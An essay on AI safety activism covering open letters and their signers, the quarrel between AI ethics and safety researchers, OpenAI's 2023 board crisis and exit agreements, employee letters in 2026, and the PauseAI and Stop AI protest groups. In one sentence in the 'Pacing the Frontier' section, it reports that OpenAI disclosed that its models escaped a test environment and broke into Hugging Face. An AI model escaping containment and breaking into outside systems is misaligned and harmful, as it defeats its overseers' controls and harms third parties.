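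The pause letter gave people more to object to. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. A language-model researcher interviewed by Shani Murray of the University of California, Irvine, refused to sign because the letter did not focus enough on concrete dangers and workable plans. Mowshowitz also declined, calling the letter deeply flawed, but signed both later texts.

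The 2025 statement asked for less than the pause letter in one respect, since it left ordinary AI development alone. But many leading companies openly aim to build superintelligence, so a chief executive who signed would be asking governments to ban the company's own project. None of the ten people at the top of the list ran an AI company. The list included Bannon; Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once headed the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

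The 2025 statement made the strictest demand but still collected the most signatures. In mid-2026 the institute's web pages gave its total as either 71,390 or 134,015, and the pause letter's as 31,810. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signers for the extinction statement on the day it came out. These totals are poor evidence of how wording affects support, because the institute invited the general public to sign, while the Center's list consists mostly of professors, executives and officials. The institute's early counts were also unreliable. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that people added fake signatures to the pause letter, including one for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, before the institute began to verify names. A stronger demand therefore seems to lose particular signers, especially those who would have to obey it,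 without necessarily reducing the total.

A concession can also lose support. The policy writer Dean Ball attacked the 2025 statement, but said he would have kept quiet if it had only said nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the promise to lift the ban once the technology was safe, because he could not see how research would continue in the meantime or how anyone could enforce the rule without enormous power. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who had assumed the drafters added the condition to please people like Ball. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. The nuclear freeze campaign had faced the same difficulty, because its short demand left the hard questions for later.

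### Why people signed, and why some refused

Many people who signed the pause letter did not want or expect a pause. In spring 2023 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote to 143 early signers, received 37 replies and interviewed 21 people. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none had signed with much hope that the labs would stop for six months. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. An anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

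They signed to draw attention to the subject. Some hoped to alarm regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Others were thinking of the companies, which might have liked to slow down but feared their rivals would not. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave the companies "some cover" for being cautious and believed they had slowed down a little, though he admitted nobody could know.

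Most of them also did not expect the catastrophe the letter warned about, and talked instead about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, careless engineering and the power of a few companies. One of the few who worried mainly about extinction, the programmer James Koppel, thought that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build systems stronger than GPT-4. The study shows that a signature can be weak evidence of agreement with a text, but it can't show how common doubts were among all the signers, because the people who answered were probably more willing than most to discuss theirs.

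Other researchers took the opposite approach and refused to sign a text they largely agreed with. About the time of the 2025 statement, a few campaigners were privately circulating their own sentence in favour of a ban. They sent it to people who had worked on AI alignment, mostly outside the leading companies. Some replied that they supported a ban but would not sign, for reasons such as these:

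- They wanted different wording, or a mention of the problem they cared about most.
- They did not support a permanent ban, although the sentence did not call for one.
- They thought that taking a position on policy required more deliberation than giving an opinion on facts.
- They feared that the safety community would use up its limited political influence before a crisis made action possible.
- They did not consider themselves experts, or did not want the publicity.

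The organisers replied that every researcher has a favourite wording, and that changing a single word would mean asking all existing signatories to agree again. They also offered to let people sign on condition that enough of their colleagues did. A participant in the discussion suggested first asking researchers what they would be willing to sign, and believed the Center for AI Safety had drafted its statement that way. Another said the Future of Life Institute's statement had secured some major signers before it circulated more widely, still in secret. Nobody published a count of the refusals, so it is unclear how many signatures these objections lost.

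These researchers apparently applied a higher standard than the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed. They may have seen a signature as a statement of their professional opinion, whereas Vardi and others used theirs to draw attention to a problem. An organiser who wants both groups to sign has good reason to keep the text short, but a short text can be too vague to be useful. One policymaker told a campaigner that the extinction statement could be read as a request for more research money, and did not make clear whether experts wanted international cooperation to stop anyone.

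Mowshowitz welcomed the pause letter at first, though he would not sign it, but he now thinks it did harm. He argues that it weakened the extinction statement published two months later and gave opponents a lasting excuse to treat anyone who mentions the danger as a supporter of an immediate pause. This is one commentator's impression, and the letter also introduced the subject to people who had never heard of it. Several of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed would have counted that as success.

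### The charge of distraction

The best-known attack on the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. Its first reference is a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models, by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. On 31 March 2023 the four published a reply through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023).

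Their first complaint was that the letter focused on imaginary dangers and ignored what companies were already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting people who may live in the far future is a leading moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology.

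Their second complaint was that the letter overstated the technology's powers. It described "powerful digital minds" that even their creators could not control. In the critics' view, such language encourages people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine for harm that is the responsibility of the company that built it. They agreed that unelected technology executives should not make the decisions about AI, but thought the same of academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted a say for people such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. Their main practical demand was for laws forcing companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

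The think tank Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) supported them three days later. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted a view of AI that benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. After the extinction statement, an essay in Scientific American repeated the charge, contrasting the "end-of-days hype" around AI firms with wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care.

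The four critics went too far when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the public with propaganda, and it called for legal liability and for watermarks, a request the critics themselves praised. They were right that it did not mention exploited workers or the use of people's data without permission. They also caught an embarrassing footnote that listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused, although eugenics had already done great harm.

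The institute gave a mainly practical reply in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published the same day as the critics' statement. It said the pause would affect only a few projects, and would not stop AI research in general or remove existing products from the market. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, in a letter that asked for three American policies against both "present harms and emerging threats". The letter answered the complaint about priorities better than the FAQ did, though it came half a year later.

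The safety side can also point out that the two concerns need not compete. An independent audit can look for both racial bias and dangerous capabilities, and a liability law covers harms of any size. The charge of distraction holds only if attention to extinction takes money, press coverage or lawmakers' time away from other problems. That is possible, but the critics offered no figures for it in 2023. The opposite is also possible, since a legislator alarmed about extinction may go on to read about deepfakes.

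The charge of flattery is hard to apply to the pause letter, because a company gains little from a campaign to stop it training its next model. It fits the extinction statement better. Executives who say that their product might end the world are also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors. But a company can profit from a true warning, so we can't judge the size of the danger from this motive. AI systems have also become far more capable since 2023, which makes fears about powerful systems harder to dismiss as hype. The complaints about workers, data and discrimination do not depend on how capable the systems are.

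Safety researchers complain in turn that ethics researchers often ask for justice or inclusion without specifying what an engineer should change in a model. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "scoping argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. An ethicist could answer that many of the remedies are laws or working conditions, which no engineer can build into a model.

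### Whether there are really two camps

Bristow and colleagues argue in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024) that the idea of two hostile camps is misleading. Opinions about AI vary along many lines, and the two communities have considerable goodwill toward each other. They warn that once people sort themselves into two groups, stereotypes spread and people with mixed views keep quiet for fear of being alone.

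They recommend that institutions employ teams for both sets of concerns, and that people on each side say publicly when they agree with the other. They call someone who does this a "surprising validator". They also want researchers to test disputed claims where they can. Nobody had tested the charge of distraction when the quarrel broke out.

The signatures partly support them. The pause letter's signers included Vardi, who told Struckman and Kupiec that "doomsday is not upon us" and wanted to deal with present dangers. The extinction statement's signers included the head of AI ethics at Google Photos and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has since studied how the two fields might cooperate. Gebru signed a statement against AI harms that summer alongside researchers from Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.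 Another signer, the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson, agreed that present harms and uncertain future risks both deserve urgent attention. Members of the two camps have since protested together.

But a false binary can affect people's careers and friendships, and someone can believe both problems matter while working with only one set of colleagues. Two recent studies looked for the division in published research.

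### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller examined who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if its keywords all came from one field, which left only 609 mixed papers. They then mapped collaborations among 4,564 researchers who had at least two papers in the collection.

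They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, compared with the roughly half expected if the two groups had mixed at random. But the result probably makes the division look cleaner than it is, because 51% of these researchers had published work with keywords from both fields. The study also reports that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher stayed within safety, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher stayed within ethics. These three percentages are what we would expect if each researcher had been counted in only one group. For example, 100 collaborations within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between them would produce almost exactly those figures. The researchers who do both must therefore have been left out or assigned to one group.

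Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of researchers lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields. However, the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network. The share of safety-ethics pairs within five steps of each other is a better indication of distance. It was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which is a real but fairly modest gap.

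The second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, first released in March 2026 and later revised), examines what 3,555 papers discuss. About half come from the two main AI ethics conferences. Because the safety field has no main conference of its own, the rest come from an earlier collection of safety research and from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. One author sorted the papers by the risks and remedies in their titles and abstracts. A language model then scored the full texts on how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two.

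| Type of paper | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Does not seriously discuss the other field or combine the two | About 3,370 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Places the two sets of concerns side by side | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discusses disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Rejects the other field's way of seeing the problem | 32 |

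Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 1.5% of them were. Open hostility is therefore rare in the research literature, and most authors just write about something else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengagement a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions, which is too strong for many of these papers. Someone who has found a way to make image recognition more reliable may have no reason to discuss longtermism. The classification is also uncertain, because when the two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

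The study found more overlap in subject matter than one might expect from the 95.4% figure. Researchers in both fields want to understand how AI systems reach their decisions, doubt that standard tests measure what they are supposed to, and think governance is too weak. They often approach these problems differently. Safety researchers study a model's inner workings to predict and control it, while ethics researchers ask whether someone refused a loan by a computer can find out why and appeal.

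The two fields cooperate most on questions of human values and barely at all on engineering. About 30% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, against 10% of the disengaged ones. No bridging paper dealt with protecting models against deliberate attacks, which a fifth of the disengaged papers covered.

A survey from August 2026 suggests that researchers' training may divide them as much as the choice between safety and ethics. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) questioned 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines than the others and placed less value on studies of people. Most participants were recruited through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so researchers who avoid such events may be even more divided.

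### The case against forcing a merger

Roytburg and Miller want the two fields to become one discipline. They propose tests that check the same model for both fairness and resistance to misuse, and conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious. They want researchers to work on shared problems, but doubt that the communities or their philosophies can or should merge. Separate groups can follow different ideas without watering them down in a "forced synthesis". Some disagreements are about values, such as how much weight to give future people, and more data will not resolve them. If researchers had to produce a common position, the weaker side might stop voicing its objections. Even confrontation can be useful, because it makes people explain whose evidence they trust and who pays for their work.

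This is a good argument against a single organisation or doctrine, but complete separation also causes problems. For example, methods that stop a chatbot from producing abusive language have sometimes made it more biased against minorities. A safety team might count such a method as a success, and an ethics team would later have to repair the damage. The two teams would do better to test the method together, which they could do without agreeing about extinction.

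Campaigners need even less agreement than researchers do. The preamble to the 2025 statement mentions lost jobs, civil liberties and national security as well as extinction, so people could sign for any of these reasons without agreeing on much else. Van Dyke and Amos describe other loose coalitions that work this way. ControlAI's refusal to promote AI ethics may therefore do it little harm when it collects signatures, but more if it ever needs ethics groups to help run a campaign.

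## OpenAI: departures, the 2023 board crisis and agreements not to speak

Employees of AI companies who sign an open letter may risk their jobs, friendships and shares, while outsiders usually risk little. Employees can also leave, and OpenAI's staff have both signed letters and left. The company began as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and it has since lost several groups of the people who worried most about the dangers.

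Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways members can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by objecting, which he called voice. Objections carry more weight when the objector might leave. But the people who care most are often the first to go, and those who stay may then object less effectively. Hirschman also recognised that people can leave an organisation and still be affected by it. Parents who move their child out of a bad public school still live among the people it educates. Similarly, a researcher who quits an AI company is still affected by what it builds, and so has a reason to keep criticising it.

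### The departures that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020, and several colleagues left at about the same time to start Anthropic with him. Vox reported in a 2023 profile that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI. They said they had left to build a company that put safety first from the start.

Their plans for governing Anthropic fit this explanation. They designed a trust whose members would have no financial stake in the company but would eventually choose three of its five directors, so that the trust could overrule investors.

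Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who stayed and was on the other side of the dispute from Amodei, described something closer to a power struggle. In a 2023 memo he wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman, another co-founder, fired. He faulted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. When lawyers questioned him about the memo in October 2025, Sutskever said he thought the conditions were unfair but did not know precisely what they were (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

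The founders can't have objected simply to building larger models, because Amodei had pushed OpenAI to make GPT-3 as large as 10,000 specialised chips would allow. The two explanations are compatible, since anyone who expected OpenAI's leaders to handle a dangerous technology badly would have had good reason to want control of the research. The founders and OpenAI also appear to have promised not to disparage each other, on terms that neither has published, so we can infer little from their public silence about the details.

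The departure of Anthropic's founders removed some of OpenAI's most senior internal critics and created a strong competitor. Anthropic later offered safety researchers another place to work, but it also joined the AI race its founders had worried about and has since weakened some of its safety pledges.

### How the board dismissed Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. By autumn 2023 its six members were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at the company, and Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who did not. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

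Much of what is now public about Altman's firing comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its mission. The judge dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 after a jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case was not about whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her claims with the other people involved and told the lawyers that it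 hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The crisis then unfolded over less than a week:

- On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive.
- On Friday, they told Altman by video call a few minutes before announcing it. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company, as did three senior researchers.
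- On Saturday, investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign, then let the deadline for a deal pass. That weekend they also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and recalled that the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.
- On Sunday, Altman negotiated at OpenAI's offices, with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, as mediator. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and announced that it stood by its decision.
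- On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and it offered jobs to the rest of the staff. Some 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed.
- Late on Tuesday, the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it.

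The board had given almost no reasons in public. Fortune (2026) reported that at the trial Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and blamed "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish a written report, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

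### Whether secrecy cost the board the contest

The staff's letter gives some support to the view that secrecy ruined the board's case. Its signatories complained about how the directors had removed Altman and Brockman, and Murati later testified that the process had been neither trustworthy nor transparent. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors had published nothing that would help employees judge whether this was true. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Altman's allies spread a false account of the dismissal, and the board's silence would have made that easier.

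The directors could hardly have consulted widely without alerting Altman, who might then have rallied support before they could act. But their secrecy before the vote also meant that nobody tested Sutskever's second-hand evidence. They had less reason to stay silent once Altman was gone, although an explanation could still have exposed Murati as a source and led to a lawsuit.

The main difficulty for this view is that Murati and Sutskever, the two insiders who knew most about the board's reasons, also changed sides. More disclosure would not have told either of them much they did not know. Murati had supplied much of the evidence. According to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team about her part in the decision. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind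 would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that her complaints had been about management and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said he reversed himself to save the company.

Employees may also have signed to protect the money they expected from selling their shares. Investors were about to buy those shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his own shares, though his lawyer would not let him say what they were worth. Employees may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board or fear of standing out. Comparing staff who owned many shares with recent recruits might help separate these motives, but about 97% of employees signed, so there are very few refusals to study.

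Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable, because it would let employees keep working together under Altman. Hirschman would have recognised the letter as a kind of boycott, in which people threaten to leave but promise to stay if they get what they want. But the offer can't explain why the board was wavering on Saturday, two days before Microsoft made it. The threat also seems to have moved some directors less than the staff expected. On Sunday night Murati texted Altman that the board members "don't care if everyone quits".

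Toner had told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. This is defensible if a charity's directors think its business has become dangerous, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose careers depended on that business. Sutskever shared many of her concerns about Altman but disagreed with her on this point.

By staying silent, the board probably lost the support of employees it might have persuaded, but an explanation on Friday would not have removed the employees' financial interests or Microsoft's power. The directors could legally choose a new chief executive, but other people controlled the staff, money and computers that person would need.

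### Later departures and the price of criticism

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. He testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, so his exit was not simply a protest. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned the same month. He complained that his team had not received the resources management had promised, and then joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. Late that year the company also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of human-level AI. Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, testified that OpenAI let the staff look for other jobs at the company, but that she left because she saw none that would let her continue the work.

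Many people who left could not speak as freely as Leike. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, in which they promised never to criticise the company or disclose the promise itself.

OpenAI enforced the agreements through equity. It paid employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Its documents allowed it to cancel units that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign. It could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales where they could sell their units, and they had few other ways to sell because OpenAI was a private company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

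In Hirschman's terms, the agreements let people exit only if they gave up their voice. The agreements also barred people from mentioning them, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was satisfied or bound by contract.

Altman apologised within days. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, promised not to cancel earned equity and released former employees from the clause, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them. That exception would presumably have left any agreement with Anthropic's founders in force.

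In July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, disclosed that Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had recently begun removing the clauses and would not enforce the old ones. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that some agreements had been unclear on this point. Habryka disputed that the agreements he had seen were unclear. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, confirmed that his agreement had explicitly barred him from mentioning its existence, though the company had since released him from it. Nobody has shown that Anthropic threatened to take back equity people had already earned, so its terms may have been less coercive than OpenAI's.

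Nanda and Kokotajlo had both signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter of June 2024 from 13 current and former employees of AI companies. It asked the companies for four commitments:

1. They would not use contracts to stop people criticising them over risks.
2. They would give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
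3. They would support a culture of open criticism.
4. They would not retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

The signers argued that whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks from AI were not yet subject to any law. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees all signed anonymously, which suggests they did not think it was safe to criticise their employer even after it had changed its contracts.

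### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, far more employees spoke up. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). A week before the letter came out, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

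The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause. They wanted the option of slowing later, because no company could do it alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals.

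This made the letter easy to support. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Dean Ball, who had attacked the 2025 call for a superintelligence ban, signed as an OpenAI employee. Sutskever and Leike also signed, so some people who had left OpenAI were again making a joint demand with people who had stayed.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an early count of signatures by company:

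| Company | Signers | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough because LinkedIn data depends on what people enter in their profiles. By another estimate, OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, which would mean nearly 8% signed. Either figure is far below the 97% who demanded Altman's return, though that letter concerned an immediate threat to the company, while the signers of this one asked the government to prepare for a possible future problem.

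MIRI's Nate Soares called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it still played down the danger. He objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", saying that AI also has the potential to kill everyone. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought stronger language would have lost important signers. Some signers went further in their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

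The letter shows that hundreds of employees could publicly express fear of what their industry was building. It is weaker evidence that they could oppose their employers, because it contained no requests to the companies and had the support of the companies' leaders. The 13 signers of 2024, by contrast, had asked the companies to give up some of their power over critics.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

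Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on training new models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), and sign-ups to protest groups rose.

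Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he no longer had anything to gain from exaggerating the power of its technology, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the race to force companies to cut corners in future. His resignation is therefore better evidence of an informed insider's view of the risk than of any particular misconduct.

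Two colleagues supported Coxon publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the company's more senior employees were more worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both men. Their posts made Coxon's claims about private fears harder to dismiss as the complaints of one disaffected employee. His exit seems to have strengthened voice inside the company, whereas Hirschman feared that exit would weaken voice.

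In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon's warning had spread when so many similar ones had not. Confirmation from colleagues, Anthropic's reputation for caution and the summer's hacks probably all helped, but one case can't show which mattered most. Fortune (2026) complained that such posts left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

Coxon suggested remedies, including agreements between companies to slow down and a temporary ban on certain advances, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race. Nolan describes him as urging other employees to follow his lead, but she quotes him asking them to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning.

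## PauseAI and Stop AI: a split over breaking the law

PauseAI, one of the protest groups that gained members after Coxon resigned, began in Utrecht in May 2023. Joep Meindertsma named it after that spring's pause letter and held the first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). He owns a software firm and uses AI tools from Google and OpenAI. When Transformer described the protest groups as opposed to AI, PauseAI objected that many of its members were techno-optimists who had been excited about the technology until they began to fear it.

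The network has an international body, PauseAI Global, and a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on animal welfare. She came from effective altruism but has become increasingly critical of it.

The early protests were tiny. About 20 people came to one in London in May 2024. When their chant reached "When do we want it?", somebody suggested "Later?", according to Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*

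### PauseAI's rules for protesters

PauseAI US described its rules in a November 2025 statement, which a forum user posted alongside WIRED's reporting from that week. Volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers consult the authorities and the building's security staff when planning each protest. They check the signs and reject some, because a picture of blood or a figure of speech might look like a threat. One volunteer keeps the pavement clear. Elmore told Goldman that the group also vets volunteers and tightly controls its message so that nobody associates it with extreme views.

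The resulting protests are orderly and sometimes theatrical. In summer 2025 PauseAI put Google DeepMind on mock trial outside its London headquarters, with a makeshift jury and a judge banging a gavel. Tech Times' *Google DeepMind Slammed by Protesters Over Broken AI Safety Promise* (2025) explains that Google had promised at a 2024 summit to have outsiders evaluate its models and to publish detailed reports. PauseAI accused the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without doing so, and asked only that it keep its word. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition* puts attendance at PauseAI's London protest that summer at a few dozen.

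In Zald and Ash's terms, PauseAI is mostly an inclusive organisation, meaning it asks little of its members. But it is strict about tactics, so a member who wanted to block a door had to give up the idea or pursue it outside PauseAI.

### Why Stop AI's founders left

Sam Kirchner, an electrical technician in his twenties, ran his own protests under the name No AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at most mental tasks. On 12 February 2024, PauseAI US organised a protest with him, under its usual rules, outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices.

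Guido Reichstadter, who was in his forties, had more experience of breaking the law. Morgan (2026), who interviewed him for UnHerd, writes that in 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. He and Kirchner founded Stop AI later in 2024.

The two sides describe the break differently. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. According to her organisation's statement, PauseAI's leaders would not let the two men take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, so they started Stop AI. Reichstadter's account, as Morgan tells it, does not mention an expulsion. He met Kirchner through PauseAI, they bonded over civil resistance, and they formed a new group because PauseAI did not allow it.

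Both versions give the same cause. Elmore was speaking in April 2026, just after an attack on Sam Altman's home, so she had good reason to stress how firmly she had got rid of them. PauseAI US also says it has not worked with Stop AI since the new group began.

The groups also have different demands. PauseAI asks for a temporary pause, while Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban on both AGI and superintelligence. In a 2024 press release, Kirchner argued that PauseAI might look radical to "AI people and techies" but not to the general public, and that the public would not find stopping AGI altogether radical either. This argument supported a stronger demand, which PauseAI might have accommodated, but it did not justify chaining doors.

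Balser's theory does not fit this split very well. None of the accounts mentions an arrest, a new donor or a political opening that triggered it. Reichstadter already believed in breaking the law, found a group that forbade it, and soon left or had to leave.

### Blockades, a trial and quarrels with other campaigners

Stop AI's best-known blockade took place on 22 February 2025, when members chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down outside it. Police told them they could continue protesting from the pavement a few feet away, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. The protesters refused to move, so officers cut the chain. Transformer reports three arrests, including Reichstadter's.

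The group welcomed the prospect of a trial because a jury of ordinary people would hear about the danger of extinction. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked onto the stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Altman with a subpoena to testify. The court quashed it in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

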